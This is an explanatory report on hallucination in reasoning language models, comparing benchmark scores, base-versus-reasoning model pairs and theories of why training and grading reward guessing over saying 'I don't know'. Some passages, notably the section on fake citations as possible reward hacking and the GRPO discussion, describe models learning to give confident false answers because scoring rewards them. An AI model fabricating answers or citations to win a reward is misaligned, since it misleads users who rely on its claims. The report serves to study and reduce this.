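In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists 3,000 questions. At the start of November, Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model from the same family, at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon had the best net score, 54, compared with 46 for Fable.

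We can estimate the right and wrong answers behind the last two from those numbers. Fable, the most accurate model on the list, gets about 22 questions in 100 wrong, so its hallucination rate must be near 70%. That means it gives a false answer to most of the questions it can't answer correctly. Carbon gets about 59 right and only 5 wrong.

These measures are easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) used Carbon's net score to call it the model least likely to hallucinate, but Argon had the lower hallucination rate.

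Argon's fall from 15% to 4% is puzzling. This rate is calculated only from questions the model didn't answer correctly, so dropping easy questions shouldn't have changed it much. The model or its settings may also have changed. Memorised questions are less likely to explain the standings as a whole, because Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, net scores on its public questions were on average only 0.2 points lower than on its private ones.

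### Whether the 2025 pattern held

These scores don't fit on a single scale, as the results for o3 show. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on questions about people and 51% on SimpleQA. Vectara's figure for it was 6.8%. On the hardest part of *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on small artificial grid worlds, its average rate was 15.5%. The tasks, graders and denominators all differ, so averaging the four rates would be meaningless.

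Models also rank differently from test to test. On Vectara's test, o3 did poorly compared with its contemporaries, but on those HalluWorld tasks it had the lowest hallucination rate, ahead of the much later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Models can be compared fairly only on the same version of the same test.

On that basis, the 2025 pattern did not hold for OpenAI. Its reasoning models gave fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience with each of the three generations in the table. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both did better on HalluHard with reasoning on.

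Google's results were more uneven, but they also ended up better. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that model on AA-Omniscience, and The Decoder reported 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the spring of 2026. Argon's rate was 15% that autumn. Much of that improvement probably came from abstaining more, since Argon's accuracy was well below Astra's. Still, Google's models got better at reasoning over the same period, so improving their reasoning didn't stop Google from training them to abstain.

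There is less evidence on DeepSeek. R1 did worse than V3 at summarising in 2025, and V3.2 did about equally well on HalluHard with reasoning on or off. The first result compares two separately trained models and the second compares two modes of one model, so together they don't show that reasoning training ever did harm, or that it had stopped doing harm by V3.2.

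## Reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

Many reasoning models were built from ordinary models that anyone can download, so researchers can ask both versions the same questions. Both start with the knowledge from the same pretraining, so any gap between their results must come from later training or from how the researchers ran the test. Two models on a leaderboard may also differ in size, age and pretraining text, which makes the cause of a gap harder to identify.

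A reasoning model has usually been trained with new examples, new rewards and a new method all at once, so a gap between it and the model it was built from shows the combined effect of these changes. None of the studies of finished models below meets the standard that Yu and colleagues set, which is to change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Answer length also varies. A longer answer gives a checker more claims to find fault with, so error rates from long and short answers aren't comparable.

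### Twelve pairs on two quizzes

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested 12 pairs on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a much easier set of 17,944 questions. TriviaQA normally comes with excerpts from Wikipedia, but the team left them out so that the models had to answer from memory. They sorted the pairs by training recipe. Some of the reasoning models had fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, as R1 did. Others had reinforcement learning alone, like R1-Zero, or only distillation from a stronger model. The figures are accuracy, before and after:

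| Recipe | Starting or comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-9B → Z1-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base → Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-Base → RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
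| | Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B-Base → Qwen3-14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

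All four models trained with the full recipe improved on both tests. Reinforcement learning alone lowered accuracy in five of six results, and MiMo-7B lost about two-thirds of its TriviaQA score. The distilled models had a few small gains, but each model's average across the two tests fell by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

The evidence for the full recipe is weaker than the four-out-of-four result suggests. The Qwen3-32B row compares a single model with its thinking mode off and on, so it can't show what the training did. For R1 and Z1-9B, the team couldn't run the actual starting models and used closely related ones instead. A net gain can also hide new errors. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) reports that switching on Qwen3's thinking mode corrected some TriviaQA answers but made others wrong that had been right.

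That leaves GLM-4-32B and the reasoning model built from it as the only clean pair with the full recipe. The reasoning model scored 0.6 points higher on SimpleQA, or about 26 of 4,326 questions, which could be chance. Its 2.7-point gain on TriviaQA, which has four times as many questions, is too large to be chance.

Another problem is that Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, although o3's accuracy on PersonQA rose even as it produced more false claims. Their grading model could mark an answer as "not attempted", but they didn't publish how often it did.

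### How the answers went wrong

The team then examined wrong answers from one model of each type and described two faults. In the first, flaw repetition, the model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea in slightly different words. In the second, the final answer contradicts the chain of thought. For example, when asked who founded the jazz group Red Hot Peppers, a distilled model tentatively settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought but then answered "Fred Hager".

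On TriviaQA, 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers showed repetition and 4.3% contradicted the model's own reasoning. The figures were 5.8% and 1.0% for GLM's Z1-32B, which was trained with the full recipe, and 17.9% and 1.7% for a small distilled Qwen model.

These two faults explain only part of the 20 points of accuracy that DeepMath-Zero lost. It got about 66 questions in 100 wrong, and the faults appeared in at most 12 or 13 of those. Even if it would have got all 12 or 13 right without the faults, seven or eight points of the loss would remain unexplained.

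Part of the collapse in accuracy among models trained by reinforcement learning alone may come from failing to finish an answer rather than from hallucination. When the team asked DeepMath-Zero for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, it kept repeating an invented quotation and never reached a final answer. This lowers accuracy, but a user who sees only final answers would read nothing false.

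Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a model gives the same answer eight times out of ten, answers like that should be right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and correctness is the calibration error, so lower is better:

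| Reasoning model | Recipe | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM Z1-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 0.110 | 0.183 |

Calibration improved with the full recipe and got worse with the other two. But GLM's model started out the worst calibrated and ended up only slightly better calibrated than the distilled Qwen2.5 model.

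The newspaper suggested that models "start forgetting" other tasks. If training on mathematics overwrites facts, the models that changed most would probably lose most. The team measured how far training had moved the weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, in four models. DeepMath-Zero's weights moved the least, but it lost 20 points on TriviaQA. The weights of GLM's Z1-32B moved nearly 300 times as far, and its accuracy went up. The distance the weights moved therefore doesn't by itself predict the loss of accuracy. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because a small change in the wrong place could still do a lot of harm.

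### The opposite result for R1

In May 2025, Li and Ng compared six pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and the model it was built from, and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and a grading model judges whether each answer is truthful. HalluQA is a similar test with 450 questions in Chinese. In the part of HaluEval they used, the model must pick the correct answer to a question from two candidates.

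The table gives truthful or correct answers for three of their pairs, and for two OpenAI models that they tested separately:

| | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → R1-Distill | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
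| GPT-4o and o1 | 59.0% and 62.4% | 62.6% and 70.2% | 53.1% and 56.0% |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored between 23% and 30% on the three tests, also below its partner. But OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three, so even in this study reasoning models didn't always do worse. OpenAI hasn't said that it built o1 from GPT-4o, so this compares two products rather than a true pair.

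Some of the lowest scores are suspicious. Random guessing would score about 50% on HaluEval, but the distilled 7B model scored 11.6%. Either it usually chose the false answers, or many of its responses contained no usable choice. Li and Ng also compared it with the general Qwen2.5 model, although DeepSeek built it on a version specialised for mathematics.

Their results also show that the choice of comparison model matters. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B did better on all three tests than the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, by almost ten points on HaluEval. Some of the drop in scores that looks like an effect of reasoning could be due to fine-tuning in general.

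The result for R1 is harder to dismiss, because both studies compared it with V3. R1 recalled more facts than V3 in one study and was less truthful in the other. Both results can be right, because the tests treat abstention differently. Yao's team counted correct answers, so "I don't know" scored the same as a false answer. TruthfulQA gives credit for truthful answers that don't commit, as Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. If R1 abstained less often than V3, it could give more correct answers on the first test and more false ones on the second. Neither study reports how often the two models abstained, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

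It can't account for R1's result on HaluEval, where the task is to choose between two answers and R1 did barely better than chance. Li and Ng read through 200 questions that V3 had got right and R1 wrong. Most of R1's errors came from mistakes in its reasoning. The next most common cause was a final answer that contradicted correct reasoning, the same fault that Yao's team had found. In other cases R1 reached the right answer and then kept reasoning until it reached a wrong one. So R1 may be better at recalling a fact when asked for it directly, and worse at sticking to it when shown a false alternative. R1 got all 200 questions wrong, though, so they don't show how often its reasoning led it to the right answer when V3 was wrong.

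Li and Ng blame outcome rewards, but four of their six reasoning models were distilled. Hu, Gu and colleagues compared Li and Ng's paper with Yao's in a 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, which shares two authors with Yao's study. They concluded that evidence of more hallucination in reasoning models was growing, but that the question remained open for models trained with the full recipe.

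### Long answers

People often ask for a biography or an explanation, which requires a longer answer than the name or date needed for a quiz question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested R1 and QwQ-32B on six sets of prompts that call for these longer answers. An automated checker split each response into separate claims, searched Google for evidence and counted the claims it supported. GPT-4o then judged which model in each pair gave the more helpful response.

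| | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per response | How often GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55% |

Both reasoning models had a lower share of supported claims than the models they were built from on all six sets. QwQ's result resembles OpenAI's account of o3, since a rough calculation from the averages suggests that QwQ made about five more supported claims per response than its original model and twice as many unsupported ones.

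R1, by contrast, made fewer supported claims than V3 on every set of prompts and, by the same rough calculation, about a third more unsupported ones. Lost knowledge would produce this pattern, but R1 beat V3 when Yao's team asked for single facts, so a general loss seems unlikely. R1 may instead have become less selective about which details it includes in a long answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that factuality was neglected during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, but comparing finished models can't test that.

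A claim marked unsupported may still be true, since the search may have missed the evidence, and the team didn't check the verdicts by hand. But the same checker graded both models in each pair, so its errors could explain the whole gap only if the reasoning models' writing style made it wrongly mark more of their claims as unsupported.

In both comparisons, GPT-4o judged the model with the larger share of unsupported claims to be more helpful. A developer who relied on those judgments alone would have picked the less factual model.

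### Questions that have no answer

Some questions have no good answer, and a reliable model should decline them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing questions like this and others that rest on false premises or concern things nobody knows. It mainly measures the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise counts as abstaining.

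AbstentionBench reports that reasoning fine-tuning lowered abstention by 24% on average. The paper tested 20 models, but as Ravikumar points out, that average covers only two pairs. One pair compares Llama 3.3 70B with the version distilled from R1, and the other compares Qwen2.5 32B with s1.1, which its developers fine-tuned on reasoning examples. Each reasoning model was built from the model it is compared with, but neither had reinforcement learning of its own. The best-known figure on reasoning and abstention is therefore evidence about fine-tuning on chains of thought.

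Abstention fell even in mathematics, the subject these models were trained for. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted information needed to solve ordinary math problems. The fine-tuned models often made up the missing information and solved the problems anyway. On the intact problems, s1.1 was more accurate than the model it was built from, so the fine-tuning had worked as intended.

The models expressed more doubt in their chains of thought than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to say so. A prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more often, without causing many needless refusals. Part of the problem therefore seems to be a tendency to always answer, although Kirichenko's team doubts that a prompt can fix the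 models' underlying difficulty with uncertainty.

The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developer released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved with fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers, then fell after reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Because each copy differs from the last by a single stage, comparing them isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than comparing the finished reasoning models with the models they were built from.

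However, fine-tuning also did harm, sharply reducing abstention on questions with missing context before reinforcement learning began. Tülu's training data also included examples from one of the 20 datasets, which may have inflated the earlier stages' scores.

The newer *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on things that don't exist. Its more than 60,000 invented names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", combine parts of real ones, and any response other than abstaining counts as a hallucination. Larger models and reasoning models, including one distilled from R1, often abstained no more than small general-purpose models. But the models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a good score can partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

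### Which recipes go with more errors

Distilled models had the worst results. They recalled fewer facts on average, did worse on all three of Li and Ng's tests, and abstained less often on unanswerable questions. They were not themselves trained with reinforcement learning, so the newspaper's explanation doesn't directly apply to them.

Models trained with reinforcement learning alone mostly have lower recall, but some of them also had trouble producing a final answer at all. Developers rarely train models this way. Yao's team describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the standard method for commercial flagship models.

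With that full recipe, whether reasoning models are less reliable on facts depends on the measure. Recall of short facts rose slightly in every pair, but R1 made more unsupported claims in long answers and was worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The pairs don't support the idea that the training reduced the models' factual knowledge. R1 and QwQ-32B do make more false claims than the models they were built from, but o1 doesn't.

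## Theory of why training and grading favour guessing

Some reasoning models may make more false claims, without clearly knowing less, because they are more willing to guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why language models guess at all. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, published it in *Nature* in April 2026, after a preprint in September 2025. They argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could remove many of these errors, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

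### Errors that pretraining makes unavoidable

The argument connects generating text to classifying it as valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as a rough classifier because it assigns every text a probability, so texts above some cut-off can be counted as valid and the rest as errors. A model that generated only valid texts, in the proportions found in its training data, would classify texts well. Therefore, where no classifier can separate true statements from false ones, a model fitted to its training data must generate falsehoods.

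To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an error set E, and assume that the pretraining data contains only valid ones. They test the judge on a mixture, half of it drawn from the pretraining data and half drawn at random from E. The cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Their Theorem 1 is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

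- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test mixture that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the cut-off and how often those texts occur in the pretraining data.

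The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. If the judge rejects valid texts, it does so because they fall below the cut-off. When such texts are common in the pretraining data, a calibrated model must generate texts below the cut-off about equally often. Very little of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid texts and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

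Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and a model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge therefore gets half the test mixture wrong, and δ is zero because no date is above the cut-off. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

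A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows for this through δ. Such a model is badly calibrated because its training data contains plenty of answers. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model puts too much or too little total probability on the texts above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make that correction.

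Later training doesn't have to keep δ small. The preprint from OpenAI reproduces charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. It concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. For example, a system that answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

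### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays are arbitrary facts, in the sense that no pattern would let a model work them out. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already shown that a calibrated model must get some such facts wrong. The new version adds questions and abstentions. For N training examples, with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

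Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N. The term |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The minimum error rate gets closer to the singleton rate as the amount of data grows. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the correction terms subtract only one percentage point, leaving a minimum of 19%. With a million examples, they subtract more than 12 points, leaving less than 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the minimum can't be raised much above that rate.

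The method in the proof memorises every answer it has seen, even once, and errs only on those it has never seen. The proof uses the facts seen exactly once, called singletons, to estimate how many unseen answers remain, with a technique that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%. The estimate weights questions by how often they come up, so 20% of birthday questions is not the same as 20% of people.

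The key step of the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* is that a model's output can't depend on an answer it never saw. One can therefore treat the right answer as if it were chosen at random after training, so the judge does no better than a coin toss. Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model abstains as often as its data does and guesses the rest of the time.

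Some experimental evidence supports the theory. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns ran simulations varying how much of the training set was new, and that hallucinations changed as the theory predicts.

Models are notorious for inventing references to books and papers. The singleton rate explains these errors less well, since most publications are mentioned in many places and few should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

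The OpenAI preprint puts letter-counting errors in the same category, but reasoning can fix these. It reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time, while R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Reasoning can't supply a birthday that was never in the training data.

The theorem also limits what synthetic data can do. It assumes that training examples are independent draws, and ten model-written paraphrases of one obituary are not independent. Paraphrasing would turn a singleton into a repeated fact and might help the model remember it, but it would not supply birthdays that no document mentioned.

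### Calibration and limited memory

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data, and prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. More data alone can't prevent this. But like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but not for arithmetic, because a model can work out a sum it has never seen.

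A rival theory attributes hallucination to limited memory. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) assume perfect training data and treat every statement outside it as false, so the model never has to guess about the unknown and only has to remember which statements were in the data. They prove that a model short of memory does best by giving high confidence to all of those statements and to some false ones too.

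A simple filter that accepts every true fact and a share ε of falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. Accepting 1% of falsehoods takes 6.6 bits, and accepting only 0.1% takes 10. A model with no memory to spare can accept fewer falsehoods only by also rejecting some true facts. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern of errors in small models trained on random strings and in larger models fine-tuned on real book numbers.

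Of the theoretical work, Guo and Li's comes closest to the newspaper's trade-off between mathematics and facts. They argue that language and reasoning compete with random facts for limited memory, and that the facts get less of it because they matter less to the training objective. This would explain why models have so little room for arbitrary facts, but Guo and Li did not measure whether reasoning training reduces that room further. R1's recall was slightly better than V3's, which suggests that any such effect was small in that case.

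### Why the usual scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability q of being right scores q on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some errors or hallucinations, so even there "I don't know" may score lower than a partly false answer.

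A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns q − L(1 − q) on average, which is better than zero only when:

q > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9.

The same arithmetic gives a break-even point for o1 and o3. Per 100 PersonQA questions, o3 gave about 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, if both of OpenAI's rates are shares of all questions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, those extra answers add 12 − 17L points, so o3 scores higher only if L is below 12/17, or about 0.71. At a penalty of 0.5, o3 wins by 42.5 points to 39. At a penalty of 1, o1 wins by 31 to 26. Scoring by accuracy alone means no penalty, so o3 wins by 12 points. That might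 suit someone looking up a name for a pub quiz, but not a journalist checking a biography.

### Four models told the rules

No single penalty suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tried this in February 2026 on four reasoning models, using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. These are the results per 100 questions when the prompt did not mention scoring:

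| | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

(The wrong answers follow from the published scores, because a score with a penalty of 1 is right answers minus wrong ones.)

The check removed 30 of GPT-5's 44 wrong answers and only 7 of its right ones. But it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

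The next table uses a penalty of 1 throughout, written as points per 100 questions:

| | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score, by between 3 and 20 points, and the check raised it again. When the stated penalty was zero, the rule told models always to guess, so the team changed the procedure to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The check also helped in this case, but not by getting models to abstain.

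The models adjusted to the rule, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better to answer "I don't know" to everything. This suggests that models guess for reasons beyond not being told the penalty for an error.

A smaller comparison in the same paper is more useful for interpreting hallucination rates. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. When the prompt said there was no penalty and it should guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its hallucination rate, as a share of all questions, nearly quadrupled though the model was unchanged. With the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right, so GPT-5-mini seems to have slightly more factual knowledge than the model it replaced, even though its accuracy is lower when the prompt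 has no scoring rule.

### A lucky guess during training

Benchmarks influence which models developers release, but reinforcement learning uses a score to train the model directly. GRPO, DeepSeek's method, reinforces answers that score above their group's average.

Suppose a model tries a hard question eight times under right-or-wrong scoring. It answers "I don't know" seven times and guesses correctly once. The mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each abstention about −0.38, so training makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely.

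If that one guess is wrong instead, all eight answers score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong guess has a negative advantage only if another answer in the group is right, and an abstention in that group would have the same negative advantage, so abstaining never beats guessing wrongly. Lucky guesses will be rare when there are 365 possible dates and common when there are four options, but training favours guessing in both cases.

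When a group contains one wrong guess and seven abstentions, the guess gets about −2.65 and each abstention gets +0.38, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty has no effect here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. In groups like this one, the break-even chance of being right is therefore always 50%, instead of L/(1 + L) for a penalty of L. Setting a penalty of 9 would not make these groups train a model to answer only when it is 90% sure. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, would keep the intended threshold. In ordinary GRPO, the size of the penalty does matter when a group contains both right and wrong guesses.

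### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng, who found more hallucination in R1 than in V3, blame outcome rewards for a different reason. They offer three theorems about how training behaves when a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, but don't compare guessing with abstaining.

Li and Ng analyse the variance of the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model. If the model answers correctly with probability p, this variance is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.01. The spread does grow relative to the average, because the standard deviation equals the mean when p is 0.5 and is about ten times the mean when p is 0.01. Li and Ng describe the variance itself as extremely high when p is small, but their proof makes the claim in the relative form.

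On hard questions, then, most attempts leave the model unchanged, and an occasional success changes it by a comparatively large amount. That could make training unstable, but it doesn't explain why an unstable model would give false answers rather than abstain or answer correctly. The formula also describes a simpler method than GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score before updating the model.

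Another theorem concerns entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different answers. Li and Ng argue that a model must keep its entropy above some minimum to find answers that earn a reward, and that this spread leads to more hallucination. But their proof starts by requiring every unexplored answer to have at least a small probability, which already amounts to requiring high entropy. They show that a model needs to explore to avoid getting stuck, but not that training makes it explore. A model can earn the maximum reward with zero entropy by giving the same correct answer every time. Training also tends to narrow the range of answers, because it raises the probability of those that have already earned a reward.

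Their remaining theorem describes a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Every attempt scores zero, so the gradient is zero and training doesn't change the model. The theorem is correct, and it explains why a confident error can persist through a long run of reinforcement learning. It doesn't explain why errors would increase, since the model must have learned that wrong answer some other way. It also applies to a model that always says "I don't know", because that model scores zero on every attempt too.

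### Objections to the incentive account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of the preprint, doubts that better scoring could solve the problem. It accepts that benchmarks influence behaviour but attributes the problem to the models' design, because they represent patterns in text rather than the things the text refers to. On this view, a model can't tell when it lacks grounds for an answer, so "I don't know" is only another phrase it has learned to produce in certain contexts.

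The GPT-5-mini result counts against the strong form of this objection. The model was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only about 9% of the additional questions it answered when the prompt told it to guess. Whatever the mechanism, it was therefore declining mostly questions it would have got wrong. The objection is stronger as a claim about degree, since the four larger models answered too often even when the prompt stated the penalty.

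OpenAI had already taken the opposing view in its summary of the preprint, saying that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and his co-authors don't appear to have published a direct reply to the rebuttal, and the *Nature* version still attributes hallucination to training and evaluation rather than to an inherent defect.

*Paper close reading*, a forum commentary on the preprint, suggests a simpler cause, which is that human graders and the models used in their place reward plausible falsehoods by mistake because they don't know everything. This would matter most where graders judge open-ended answers without an answer key, as in R1's training on general prompts, and much less for mathematics problems with known answers. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Credit for abstaining would address the incentive to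 guess, but a grader who can't spot a false date would still reward an answer that contains one.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that the theory names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but does not separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them by putting 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. Some questions concerned real but obscure publications, and others had no correct citation. A model would be unlikely to know a reference for either kind of question, but the honest answer would differ between the two.

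In Naboulsi's study, citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% after later training. Asking for citations also raised it by 47.8 percentage points more in the trained models than in the base models. Naboulsi had predicted before running the study that the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest, but it was not. The trained models may simply have been following an instruction to supply references. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are possibly a product of the reward, and that proving this would require changing the reward during training.

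The proposed remedy also has a gap. Ravikumar argues that rescoring a benchmark changes what a model learns only if the benchmark is also used as training data. Otherwise, it changes which models score well, and developers would still have to change their training in response.

### Why reasoning models might guess more

The theory covers language models in general. GPT-4o and o3 were both pretrained and evaluated on accuracy-based benchmarks, so neither pretraining nor the benchmarks can explain why one model hallucinates more than the other. The theory can explain why reasoning models hallucinate more only if their training rewards answers more strictly than other models' training does.

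When people or models compare whole replies, they can prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident mistake, and the preprint from OpenAI lists reinforcement learning from human feedback among the methods that have reduced hallucinations. A program that checks a final answer against a key gives no credit for "I don't know", so moving more of the training to such programs plausibly removes a reason to abstain. Tülu 3 abstained less after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which fits this explanation.

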